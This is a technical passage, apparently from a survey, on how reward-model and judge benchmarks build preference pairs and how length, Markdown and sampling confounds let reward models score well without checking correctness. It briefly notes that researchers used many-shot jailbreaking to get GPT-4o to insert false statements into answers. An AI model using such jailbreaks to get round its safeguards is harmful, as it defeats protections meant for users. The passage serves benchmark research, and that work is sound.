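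A later measurement suggests that the method removed length as a cue. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that the correct response is the longer one in 50% of the JudgeBench pairs whose responses differ noticeably in length. In the fixed-role Qwen and Gemma pairs that Curci and colleagues built, the chosen response was longer more than 80% of the time.

### What the JudgeBench scores measure

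Tan and colleagues showed each pair of responses to a judge twice, in swapped order, and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. When prompted only for a preference, GPT-4o scored 50.9%. It scored 56.6% with a longer prompt that included an instruction to write its own answer first.

The first result, 50.9%, shows some ability to recognise correct answers, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better than random guessing. A judge that flipped a coin each time would pick the correct response in both orders for only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first response would score 0%. Reward models score each response separately, so order doesn't affect them and chance is 50%. The five that Tan and colleagues tested scored between 59.4% and 64.3%.

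By comparison, the best reward models reached 97% on the mathematics and coding pairs in the original RewardBench. JudgeBench removes style cues and also has harder questions, so both may contribute to the difference. When Tan and colleagues had models answer the questions themselves, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64.6% right, almost the same as its 64.3% as a judge. Llama 3.1 405B got 57.7% when answering and 56.9% when judging. Many of the judges' errors may therefore come from not knowing the answer. Tan and colleagues also suspect that the RewardBench scores are inflated, because developers often train reward models on the datasets that benchmark draws from.

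A fairer test would keep the questions the same and change only who wrote the responses. Malik and colleagues did something close to this for the Factuality subset of RewardBench 2, where the chosen response is accurate and the rejected ones contain errors. They compared versions in which one model wrote all four responses with versions that drew responses at random from a pool of nine models. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. This is evidence against the idea that using a single generator automatically makes a test harder. But in the mixed versions, the same model could write chosen or rejected responses, so style was probably a weaker clue to the chosen response than it would be if one model always wrote the chosen responses and another the rejected ones.

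Scores on JudgeBench have risen a great deal since 2024. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 83.4% for its best reward model, which has only 8 billion parameters. *RLBFF* (2025) reports 76.3% for a reward model that outputs only a score and 81.4% for a generative one, which writes text before scoring. NVIDIA's larger generative reward model reached 87.4%, according to a copy of its model card hosted by a third party, FriendliAI. Li and colleagues tested newer judges in 2026.

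| System | Type | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | Judge | 50.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | Judge | 80.9% |
| *RLBFF* | Generative reward model | 81.4% |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, best model | Reward model | 83.4% |
| NVIDIA Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM | Generative reward model | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Judge, one order only | 88.9% |
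| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Judge, one order only | 93.1% |

Li and colleagues counted one verdict per pair, which is more lenient than requiring the same verdict in both orders, but that doesn't explain most of the improvement. Even if GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate in the other order and made all its mistakes there on different pairs, it would still be right in both orders on 86% of pairs. Its verdicts also changed less than any other judge's when the order was reversed.

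These results suggest that early scores were so low in large part because the questions were difficult. GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as a Skywork V2 reward model on RewardBench (92.5% against 94.0%) but 22 points higher on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with JEV, a fast judge that gives a verdict without writing any reasoning. JEV did about as well as GPT-6 Astra when the better response was apparent from the text, but did worse when the judge had to work out the answer.

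The NVIDIA model also shows that a reward model can do well on single-source pairs without training only on them. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the model trained on data that included votes on mixed-source pairs from Chatbot Arena, and its JudgeBench score rose steadily during training.

### Changing the prompt

Repeated sampling works poorly when a model almost never makes the relevant mistake. A developer can then ask the model to make the mistake, often through a system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the user's message. For some rejected responses in the Factuality subset, Malik and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the model to make subtle factual errors.

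Another way to produce a rejected response is to change the question slightly and let the model answer as well as it can. Malik and colleagues did this for the Focus subset of RewardBench 2. For a prompt about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the rejected responses answer related questions, such as how the bombings affected the environment or international relations. These responses can be fluent, accurate and well organised and still be wrong for the original prompt, so general quality should be little help in identifying them.

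Neither technique guarantees single-source pairs, since both subsets drew on several models. Even when a developer uses one generator, the two responses come from different prompts, and the extra instruction can leave traces of its own. The Factuality subset was hardest for reward models when every rejected response contained natural errors. Malik and colleagues infer that reward models are good at detecting errors that a model was asked to make. If so, a reward model trained on such errors might learn to detect them and still miss the ones a policy model makes by accident.

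The changed prompt can also produce the chosen response. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways of teaching a language model to refuse unsafe requests. Both used the model's ordinary response as the rejected one. The chosen response was a refusal written either by a person or by the model itself under a special system prompt. The human refusals were very unlike the model's own writing, and training on them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. Training on its own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects.

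### Editing a good response, and how RM-Bench builds its pairs

Editing keeps more of the text fixed than the other procedures do. The generator writes a good response, then inserts an error and ideally changes nothing else. The change can be as small as replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", as in the sentences about Schrödinger's cat.

Liu and colleagues built the chat section of RM-Bench by editing answers. They started with 519 prompts about factual matters, and GPT-4o answered each one. To get GPT-4o to add false statements to its own answers, they used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of a model doing what it would normally refuse to do. Human annotators then checked that the original answer was correct and that the edited one contained an error. Most prompts failed one of these checks, and the paper's dataset statistics list 129 chat pairs.

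The other sections use different procedures.

| Section | Chosen response | Rejected response | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | GPT-4o's answer | The same answer after GPT-4o adds factual errors | 129 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o sample with the right answer | GPT-4o sample with a wrong answer | 529 |
| Code | GPT-4o sample that passes the tests | GPT-4o sample that fails them | 228 |
| Safety, harmless requests | GPT-4o's helpful answer | GPT-4o's refusal under an over-cautious system prompt | 157 |
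| Safety, harmful requests | GPT-4o's refusal | Harmful answer from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B | 284 |

The last row is an exception to the single-source design. Liu and colleagues needed responses that contained dangerous information, and GPT-4o would presumably have refused to write many of them. These fixed-role pairs make up 64% of the safety section and 21% of the benchmark. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions differ greatly in content, so a reward model may not need to recognise the writer to choose correctly. But we can't conclude from a high score on these pairs that the model ignored the difference in style.

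The average lengths of the responses show that the procedures also differ in how well they control form. In mathematics, where Liu and colleagues sampled and sorted, chosen and rejected responses both averaged 720 tokens (words or pieces of words). In code the averages were 664 and 658. In chat, the chosen responses averaged 423 tokens and the edited ones 489, about 16% more. Editing should in principle keep length nearly constant, but here GPT-4o seems to have added false material more often than it replaced true material. (GPT-4o also rewrote every response in two plainer styles, which Liu and colleagues used to test how much form affects the scores.)

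### Choosing the best and worst by score

Essays and advice usually have no answer key, and a developer usually can't insert one clear error into them. The developer can still sample several responses from one model, have a reward model or judge score them, and pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one.

In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the language model being trained wrote four responses to each prompt, and a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response.

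*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compares pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses with other ways of choosing a pair. For each prompt, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the scores, then picks the responses with the highest and lowest scores and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven responses can form 21 different pairs, and the researchers trained a separate policy model on each kind of pair.

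Scoring responses from one model removes differences between generators, but the scorer's own biases now determine the labels. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses from a larger sample amplifies the effect of those biases. Suppose that among one model's responses to a prompt, score and length both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. If the developer samples two responses, the higher-scored one will be 0.34 standard deviations longer on average. The gap grows to 0.62 with the best and worst of four, and to 1.06 with the best and worst of sixteen. The correlation stays the same, but larger samples contain more extreme scores, which come with larger differences in length.

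The procedure also doesn't separate instruction following from general quality. That is acceptable in a dataset meant to capture overall quality, but it makes the procedure a poor choice for training a reward model to check a word limit.

The LLM-jp-4 developers tried to limit length bias by discarding any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. A scorer biased toward long answers can still give a higher score to a response that is 40% longer, and the rule has no effect on differences in tone or layout.

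## What still separates the two responses when one model wrote both?

When a model answers the same prompt twice under the same settings, the two responses differ only by chance. One may be longer or have more bullet points, but it is equally likely to be the first or the second. A classifier guessing which response came first would be right half the time, however many features it examined.

Labelling ends this symmetry because the chosen response comes from the generator's responses to the prompt that passed the verifier, and the rejected one from those that failed. These two groups can differ in any feature related to passing, so a response's style may still indicate whether it passed, even though the same model wrote both.

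### How well one feature predicts the label in single-source pairs

The formula that Curci and colleagues derived for fixed-role pairs carries over, with one generator's passing and failing responses to a given prompt in place of the two generators. The best accuracy from a single feature f, such as bullet points, is therefore

accuracy = ½ + ½ |P(f given pass) − P(f given fail)|.

Suppose one model wrote all the responses, and 20% of the passing ones and 50% of the failing ones have bullet points. The best way to guess the chosen response from bullet points alone is to pick the one without them, and to guess at random if both or neither have them. Only the rejected response has bullet points in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of pairs, where this rule is right, and only the chosen response has them in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, where it is wrong. Random guessing is right in half of the remaining 50%, so the rule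 is right in 40% + 25% = 65% of all pairs.

The gap is zero only when the feature is unrelated to passing. If half of all responses pass in this example, responses with bullet points pass 29% of the time and those without them pass 62% of the time. A reward model that penalizes bullet points has learned a real correlation in this generator's responses, but it hasn't learned to check the constraint.

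Over many prompts, the relevant quantity is the average of the gaps between passing and failing responses within each prompt. Comparing all passing responses with all failing ones can give a very different answer, because prompts differ in difficulty. For example, a generator might pass 80% of the time on an easy prompt and use bullet points in 20% of its responses, but pass 20% of the time on a hard prompt and use bullet points in 50%. Suppose that on each prompt, passing and failing responses are equally likely to have bullet points. With equally many responses to each prompt, 26% of all passing responses and 44% of all failing ones have bullet points. But the gap within each prompt is zero, so bullet points don't help distinguish the two responses in a pair.

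### When passing goes with length or format

Length limits produce the largest gaps. If a prompt asks for fewer than 50 words, every passing response is shorter than every failing one, so a scorer that always prefers the shorter response gets all such pairs right. For that prompt, the label is supposed to measure length. Length becomes a confound when the reward model applies the preference for shorter responses to prompts with no limit, or to prompts that ask for at least 300 words. Format rules work the same way. If a prompt says to use no bullet points, every failing response has them and no passing response does.

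A developer can include both minimum and maximum lengths, but the generator may not produce usable pairs for both. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave models conflicting instructions to see which they would follow. Qwen leaned strongly towards texts under 50 words, and Llama 8B towards texts over 300 words. These are preferences under conflict, not pass rates for a single instruction, but they suggest that a generator may obey one kind of limit nearly every time and the other only sometimes. The first kind would then yield few pairs because almost every response would pass, and most of the dataset would come from the second.

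Length can also matter when the constraint doesn't mention it. Suppose a model trying to avoid the letter u has an independent 97% chance of succeeding on each word. A 30-word response then passes 40% of the time and a 60-word response 16%. If the model writes half its responses at each length, 71% of the passing responses are short but only 42% of the failing ones are. Picking the shorter response, with a coin flip for ties, identifies the passing one about 65% of the time.

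In mathematics and science, reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, tend to write more when they are wrong. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that DeepSeek R1's reasoning averaged 8,118 characters for wrong answers and 3,648 for right ones. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), both models tested averaged more than 6,000 tokens for wrong responses to MATH benchmark problems and fewer than 3,000 for right ones. These averages compare answers to different questions, so differences in question difficulty could explain some or all of the gap, as in the bullet-point example.

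*ShorterBetter* (2025) compares the average lengths of a model's right and wrong responses to the same problem. Two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1 each answered 150 problems ten times, and the researchers discarded problems that a model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining problems, wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 for the 7-billion-parameter one. A developer making single-source pairs would sample and sort responses in almost the same way, so the resulting dataset would have a very large length confound.

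*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses were longer than correct ones in nearly all the models it tested. The cap on response length is one possible cause, since a response that reaches it is both long and unfinished, but the pattern held well below the cap. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found the same tendency on three sets of mathematics problems in versions of Qwen3 8B trained to reason more briefly.

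The mathematics pairs in RM-Bench show no such gap, even after Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o strip the Markdown from its solutions. The difference probably comes from the generator. GPT-4o wrote solutions of a few hundred tokens, whereas a reasoning model that is stuck can keep checking and retrying for thousands. Pairs from reasoning models may therefore need a length check, even though the GPT-4o pairs would have passed one. Keeping only the final answer might close much of the gap, but a reward model meant to judge the working needs to see it.

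### Claude 3 Haiku's coding pairs

Ordinary chat models can also produce a large length gap, even in a benchmark whose designers tried to avoid confounds. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They objected to creating rejected responses by damaging a good response or changing the prompt, because errors introduced this way may not look like natural ones.

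For the part of the benchmark that tests correctness, Frick and colleagues used four models to generate responses: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model answered up to 500 prompts from each of five tests, 32 times per prompt. The tests were MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (coding) and IFEval (checkable instructions), and each test's own verifier marked the responses. With a few exceptions, Frick and colleagues dropped prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. From the 32 responses to each remaining prompt, they drew five pairs, each with one right and one wrong response from the same model. They described the correctness labels as "naturally unbiased by response style".

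They also scored a baseline that always prefers the longer response. It got 48% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on MATH, 48% on GPQA and 52% on IFEval, all close to chance. IFEval has both minimum and maximum word counts, so length gaps in opposite directions may have cancelled out there. On the coding pairs, from MBPP-Plus, the baseline got 31%, so always preferring the shorter response would get about 69%, or slightly less if some pairs tie. Only one of the 15 reward models and judge set-ups in the same comparison did better on those pairs, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B with 74%.

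Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, traced the problem to one generator. They were training reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of forum answers, which they ranked by users' votes, and they used Preference Proxy Evaluations to follow progress. Results on the coding pairs were unusually volatile, so they looked more closely. For each pair they recorded which answer was correct and which was longer. They then computed the correlation between these two variables separately for each generator, using the phi coefficient:

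φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁.n₀.n.₁n.₀).

Here n₁₁ is the number of pairs in which the first answer is both correct and longer, and n₀₀ is the number in which the second answer is both. n₁₀ and n₀₁ count the pairs in which the correct answer is the shorter one. The terms under the root are the row and column totals. The coefficient is 0 when length and correctness are unrelated, 1 when the longer answer is always correct, and −1 when the shorter one always is. If the order of the answers is random, the shorter one is correct in (1 − φ)/2 of pairs, which gives the last column below.

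| Generator | φ between "correct" and "longer" | Shorter answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.047 | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.115 | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.133 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.619 | 81% |

Wang and colleagues called this "a severe style bias" and excluded Haiku's coding pairs. For the other three generators, the shorter answer is correct in about 53% of pairs on average.

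The length confound may also explain why accuracy was volatile. Wang and colleagues found that their reward models relied less on length as training went on. When the shorter answer is nearly always correct, even a small change in how much weight a reward model gives to length would change which answer it scores higher in many pairs, mostly in the same direction. Its accuracy would then change sharply without any change in its ability to judge code.

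Haiku already stood out in figures that Frick and colleagues had published. The length baseline's AUROC, averaged over all five tests, was 0.433 for Haiku and between 0.487 and 0.515 for the other generators. The bias on coding could be much stronger than that average suggests. If length was uninformative on the other four tests, Haiku's AUROC on coding must have been about 0.17, which fits the 81% in the table. The two papers don't match perfectly, though. With equal numbers of pairs from each generator, the shorter answer would be correct about 60% of the time, not 69%. The teams may have measured length or handled ties differently, or Haiku may have supplied more than a quarter of the pairs.

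It is unclear why Haiku's wrong programs were longer. Some models had been writing nearly identical programs for each problem, so Frick and colleagues told all four to add comments explaining each part of the code. The comments could make answers differ in length even when the code was similar. But all four generators received the instruction and only Haiku's answers showed a strong correlation between length and correctness, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation. A generator with little confounding on one kind of task may have a severe confound on another.

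### Traces of an instruction to make mistakes

When the developer asks for a bad response, the two responses come from different prompts, so they aren't interchangeable even before labelling. The formula still applies, but the two shares now describe the same model under different instructions. In effect, these are fixed-role pairs with one model in both roles.

In the chat section of RM-Bench, GPT-4o created the rejected responses by adding errors to its own answers. With Markdown removed, the rejected responses are still 16% longer than the chosen ones (406 tokens against 351), so the difference comes from extra text rather than layout. When GPT-4o condensed the responses to their key information, chosen and rejected responses both averaged 40 tokens.

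Wang and colleagues' results suggest how much this can affect a test. They measured reward models' accuracy on the original RM-Bench responses in two ways. One method compares the two responses' reward scores. The other, called style control, adds to that comparison the differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages, each with a weight fitted to the correct labels. The accuracies below are for a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 comparisons by human annotators.

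| RM-Bench section | Source of the errors | Plain-text tokens, chosen and rejected | Reward scores only | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | GPT-4o, told to add them | 351 and 406 | 51.9% | 78.3% |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o's own mistakes | 500 and 504 | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| Code | GPT-4o's own mistakes | 628 and 623 | 55.9% | 57.7% |

Style control raised accuracy by 26 points on chat and by less than two points on the other sections. The fitted weights can help by using length as a clue to the label and by cancelling the reward model's own preference for long responses. The second effect is probably large here, because a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data gained only 3.5 points on chat, from 77.5% to 81.0%. Either way, the 7-billion-parameter model's score of 51.9% is weak evidence of how well it detects factual errors. All of these chat figures are also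 imprecise because there are only 129 chat pairs.

The instruction used to write a response can predict its label even if the instruction doesn't ask for errors. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) examines 465 safety-training preference pairs whose responses were written under different instructions, including a "cautious" one and a "guardrail" one. The guardrail response is rejected in 346 pairs and preferred in 75. Wording typical of guardrail responses could therefore predict the label in up to 82% of these 421 pairs, whichever model wrote the responses.

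### Format slips that a verifier counts as errors

A verifier that looks for an answer in one format will reject a correct answer in another, so JudgeBench needed a second check. For the MMLU-Pro questions, the original check searched the response for a fixed text pattern. Tan and colleagues read the answers on which the two checks disagreed and confirmed that formatting was the cause.

Suppose 10% of the rejected responses are correct answers in a form that the verifier can't read. No chosen response has that form, so the form alone predicts the label with 55% accuracy. That is only slightly better than chance overall, but in the affected pairs both answers are correct and only the form separates the chosen response from the rejected one. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to penalize the form.

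A better verifier can prevent some of these mistakes. For the MATH problems in Preference Proxy Evaluations, Frick and colleagues replaced text matching with a program that compares answers as mathematical expressions, so that 1¾ and 7/4 count as the same answer.

These remedies don't carry over directly to instruction following, where the form of the answer may be part of the instruction. If the prompt asks for a single fraction, 1¾ fails to follow it. A second check that ignored formatting would count 1¾ as correct and remove a valid pair.

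### Scorers that choose by their own tastes

When a reward model picks among one generator's responses, its biases affect which ones it picks. Wang and colleagues showed this for length. They sampled 256 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and used reward models from different stages of training to pick the best one. Reward models from later stages picked shorter responses on average, and the 72-billion-parameter reward model picked shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter one. All of them chose from responses by the same generator, so the differences in length came from the selection.

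Frick and colleagues extended the comparison to training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each built a preference dataset from them. Each reward model's highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a random position in its ranking, the same position for all nine models. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each dataset and had visitors to Chatbot Arena compare the copies.

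After 12,190 votes, the copies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the original model had 1178. On the site's scale, the 44-point gap between the highest and lowest copies means the higher one would win about 56% of the time. Four of the nine copies rated below the original model, although the margins of error overlap. The generator, prompts and candidate responses were the same throughout, so whether a copy clearly improved or not depended only on the choice of scorer. We can't tell from the votes how much of the difference came from style, and the ratings also reflect these particular visitors' preferences.

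*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* compares labels more directly, using two sets for the same 443 safety pairs, one derived from recorded rules and the other from a judge. In 295 pairs, the judge's labels favor a response it classed as helpful compliance over one it classed as a justified refusal, a combination that never occurs under the rule-based labels. The judge's two classifications are hard to reconcile, because refusing a prompt is hardly justified if a helpful answer to it is harmless. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn to favor answering over refusing, regardless of which model generated the responses.

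Sampling settings could leak in the same way. Frick and colleagues drew a new temperature between 0 and 1.3 for each response to get more variety. The responses were still interchangeable before labelling, because every temperature came from the same distribution. But if high temperatures produce worse responses, the rejected responses will have higher temperatures on average and more of the oddities that high temperatures cause. This leak is probably small, because Sun and colleagues could barely tell from a model's text which temperature had produced it.

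### Failures that are worse in other ways

A response that fails the test may also be worse in ways unrelated to the test. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) recorded both correctness and unwanted behaviors in responses from models that take images as well as text. For the same model in the same mode, wrong responses were generally longer and showed these behaviors more often than right ones. The difference in behavior remained among responses of similar length. These are again averages over different questions, so question difficulty may explain part of the difference. To the extent that the pattern also holds within a pair, a reward model can beat chance by preferring the response with fewer unwanted behaviors, without checking the answer.

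This kind of leakage is harder to deal with than bullet points, because a reward model is usually supposed to favor good writing. If a wrong answer also rambles, the reward model should prefer the other response for both its correctness and its writing. A high score on such pairs therefore doesn't show whether the reward model can recognise a wrong answer that reads well.

Obeying the constraint can also make a response worse, as with the alphabet rule that Malik and colleagues removed. With a milder constraint, 30% of the passing responses might read awkwardly, compared with 10% of the failing ones. A reward model that scored only fluency would then pick the passing response in 40% of pairs, which is below chance. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to give awkward writing higher scores.

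Writing quality can differ in both directions within the same dataset. If failing responses are sloppier on reasoning prompts and passing responses are clumsier on prompts with letter constraints, the two differences may cancel on average but still give a reward model a shortcut on each kind of prompt.

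## How strongly do length and format sway reward models and judges?

A difference in length or layout between two responses does harm only if it affects the reward model's score or the judge's verdict. Researchers measure this effect by changing a response's form, keeping its content as constant as they can, and checking whether the score or verdict changes. The effect is very small in some systems, while others score a long, well-formatted wrong answer above a short correct one more than half the time.

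### RM-Bench's three versions of each response

GPT-4o wrote most of the responses in RM-Bench, and they tend to be long and full of Markdown. To separate content from form, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the Markdown from each response to get a detailed plain-text version, then summarise that version to get a concise one. In the chat section, the concise versions are less than a tenth as long as the originals.

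Each prompt then has three versions of the chosen response and three of the rejected one, which can form nine pairs.

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells where the chosen response is more elaborate in form than the rejected one. Normal accuracy covers the diagonal, where the forms match, and hard accuracy covers the three cells where the rejected response is more elaborate.

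Suppose a reward model gives a concise correct answer 1.0 point, adds 0.8 for detail and another 0.6 for Markdown, and subtracts 0.5 for an error. In the middle row, the detailed correct answer scores 1.8, while the wrong answer scores 0.5 when concise, 1.3 when detailed and 1.9 with Markdown. The reward model is right in the first two cells and wrong in the third. Across all the rows, its easy and normal accuracy are 100% and its hard accuracy is 0%. It penalizes every error, but it fails the hard comparisons because the penalty is smaller than the bonus for either detail or Markdown.

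A reward model whose scores didn't depend on form would be equally accurate on easy, normal and hard pairs. If its scores depended only on form, it would get 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal ones (by guessing) and 0% on hard ones.

### Hard accuracy from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average of any reward model on RM-Bench. Its accuracy on hard pairs was 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and fell to 28.4% on hard pairs in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Of the 20 best models that Liu and colleagues listed, 13 scored below 50% on hard pairs.

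| Reward model | Year of result | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 2025 | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
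| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Skywork's 2024 data | 2026 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

SOLAR, a chat model trained with DPO, did better when the wrong answer was more elaborate, so the bias can also favor the less elaborate answer.

The best results from *Skywork-Reward-V2* show that a reward model can largely overcome the bias. The gap between normal and hard accuracy was 28 points for the 2024 Skywork model but 8.5 and 3.4 points for the two best 2025 models, though all three started from Llama 3.1 8B. The main change was the training data, which grew to 26 million curated pairs. The starting model also matters, since Qwen3 8B reached only 70.1% on hard pairs when trained on the same data.

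The bias persists when the training data stay the same. *Patterning in Practice* trained Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's public 2024 dataset as a baseline for its own method. The model's hard accuracy averaged 42.4% over five training runs, slightly lower than the 2024 leader's.

Some of the hard pairs may exaggerate the problem. In the chat section, a 40-token summary of the correct answer may be paired with a 489-token response with a few false statements, and a reader might reasonably get more from the longer one. Summarising the wrong answer could also remove the error. This explanation fits mathematics less well, because the concise solutions average about 320 tokens, compared with 500 for the detailed ones, and extra explanation hardly makes up for a wrong final answer. Yet the 2024 leader's worst results on hard pairs were in mathematics.

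Hard accuracy also seems to help predict how policy models will behave. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, with the policy models trained against them. The reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat produced policy models whose benchmark scores depended less on length and Markdown. Across tests of mathematics, code and safety, the correlation between reward model and policy model performance was 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07. Four reward models are too few to confirm the relationship.

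### Preferences between versions with the same content

Every RM-Bench pair includes a wrong answer, so its scores reflect both a model's ability to detect errors and its preferences about length and format. Comparing two responses with the same content isolates those preferences.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers to 50 questions, each once in Markdown and once in plain prose. Five judges compared the two versions in both orders and could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict. For another set of pairs, Gemini expanded a short answer without adding new facts. The table gives the share of verdicts for the Markdown or longer version minus the share for the other version. A score of 0 means no net preference, and +1 means the judge always picked the Markdown or longer version.

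| Judge | Markdown, all topics | Markdown, mathematics | Markdown, creative writing | Longer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

A judge's preference for Markdown doesn't predict its preference for length. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favored Markdown but slightly preferred shorter answers. The preference for Markdown also depends on the topic. Soumik suggests that part of it may be legitimate, because headings and lists can make technical answers easier to follow.

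To check this, two people compared the versions on 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The human figure comes from only 60 verdicts, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. A rate of 97% is clearly higher, but 73% may not be. One of the two people was Soumik, and they agreed on just 53% of the pairs, which suggests that they had little shared preference. The experiment also can't show whether a judge would pick a wrong answer because of its Markdown, since neither version was wrong.

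Rewriting is an imperfect way to hold content fixed. In 16 of Soumik's 50 length pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, so Soumik had to score the verdicts by actual length. A model that adds lists to a response may also tidy its wording. To correct for this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add a feature, such as a list, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any general effect of rewriting should apply to both.

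One study tested four reward models and three judges on length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each feature. The models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. Three people also judged each pair, and they chose lists about as often as the reward models did. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, but on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

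Bharadwaj and colleagues' annotators liked lists much more than Soumik's liked Markdown. The two studies used different questions and formatting, but Bharadwaj and colleagues had far more annotators, so their result deserves more weight. A strong preference for lists is therefore not by itself evidence of a faulty reward model.

Sometimes the label should measure style. *RMGAP* (2026) holds correctness constant and varies only style, to test whether reward models can adapt to different preferences. A reward model that ignored style would do no better than chance on this test. The best of 24 reward models ranked 69.97% of the pairs correctly.

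### Padding the wrong answer

The same-content experiments do not show whether a preference for length can overturn a correct verdict. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* on 2,092 answer pairs from medicine, law, mathematics and other fields. For each correct answer, GPT-4o wrote a counterpart with one subtle error. It then made a polished version of each pair, in a more formal tone, and a padded version that lengthened only the wrong answer, to about twice its original length.

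Seven judges assessed all the versions. The researchers counted a judge as robust only if it was right on both the plain and the altered pair. GPT-4o met this standard 90.3% of the time when the altered pair was polished and 62.0% of the time when it was padded. It must therefore have judged at least 90.3% of the plain pairs correctly, so padding overturned a correct verdict in at least 28.3% of all pairs. The fourth column below gives this minimum for each judge.

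| Judge | Verdict changed by polishing | Verdict changed by padding | Correct verdict overturned by padding (minimum) | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.5% | 33.3% | 28.3% | 51.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.4% | 41.4% | 31.8% | 35.7% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% | 34.0% | 31.0% | 36.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 15.9% | 11.2% | 81.6% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 12.9% | 10.7% | 86.8% | 71.4% |
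| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7% | 12.2% | 7.5% | 66.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 5.9% | 0.8% | 68.3% | 34.5% |

GPT-4o polished both answers, so neither gained an advantage over the other, and the small effect of polishing doesn't show that the judges are indifferent to polish. The padding test does create an advantage, and it affected three of the judges far more than the rest. One of the three, GPT-4o, showed no preference for length in Soumik's experiment, where neither answer was wrong and the added text came from a different model.

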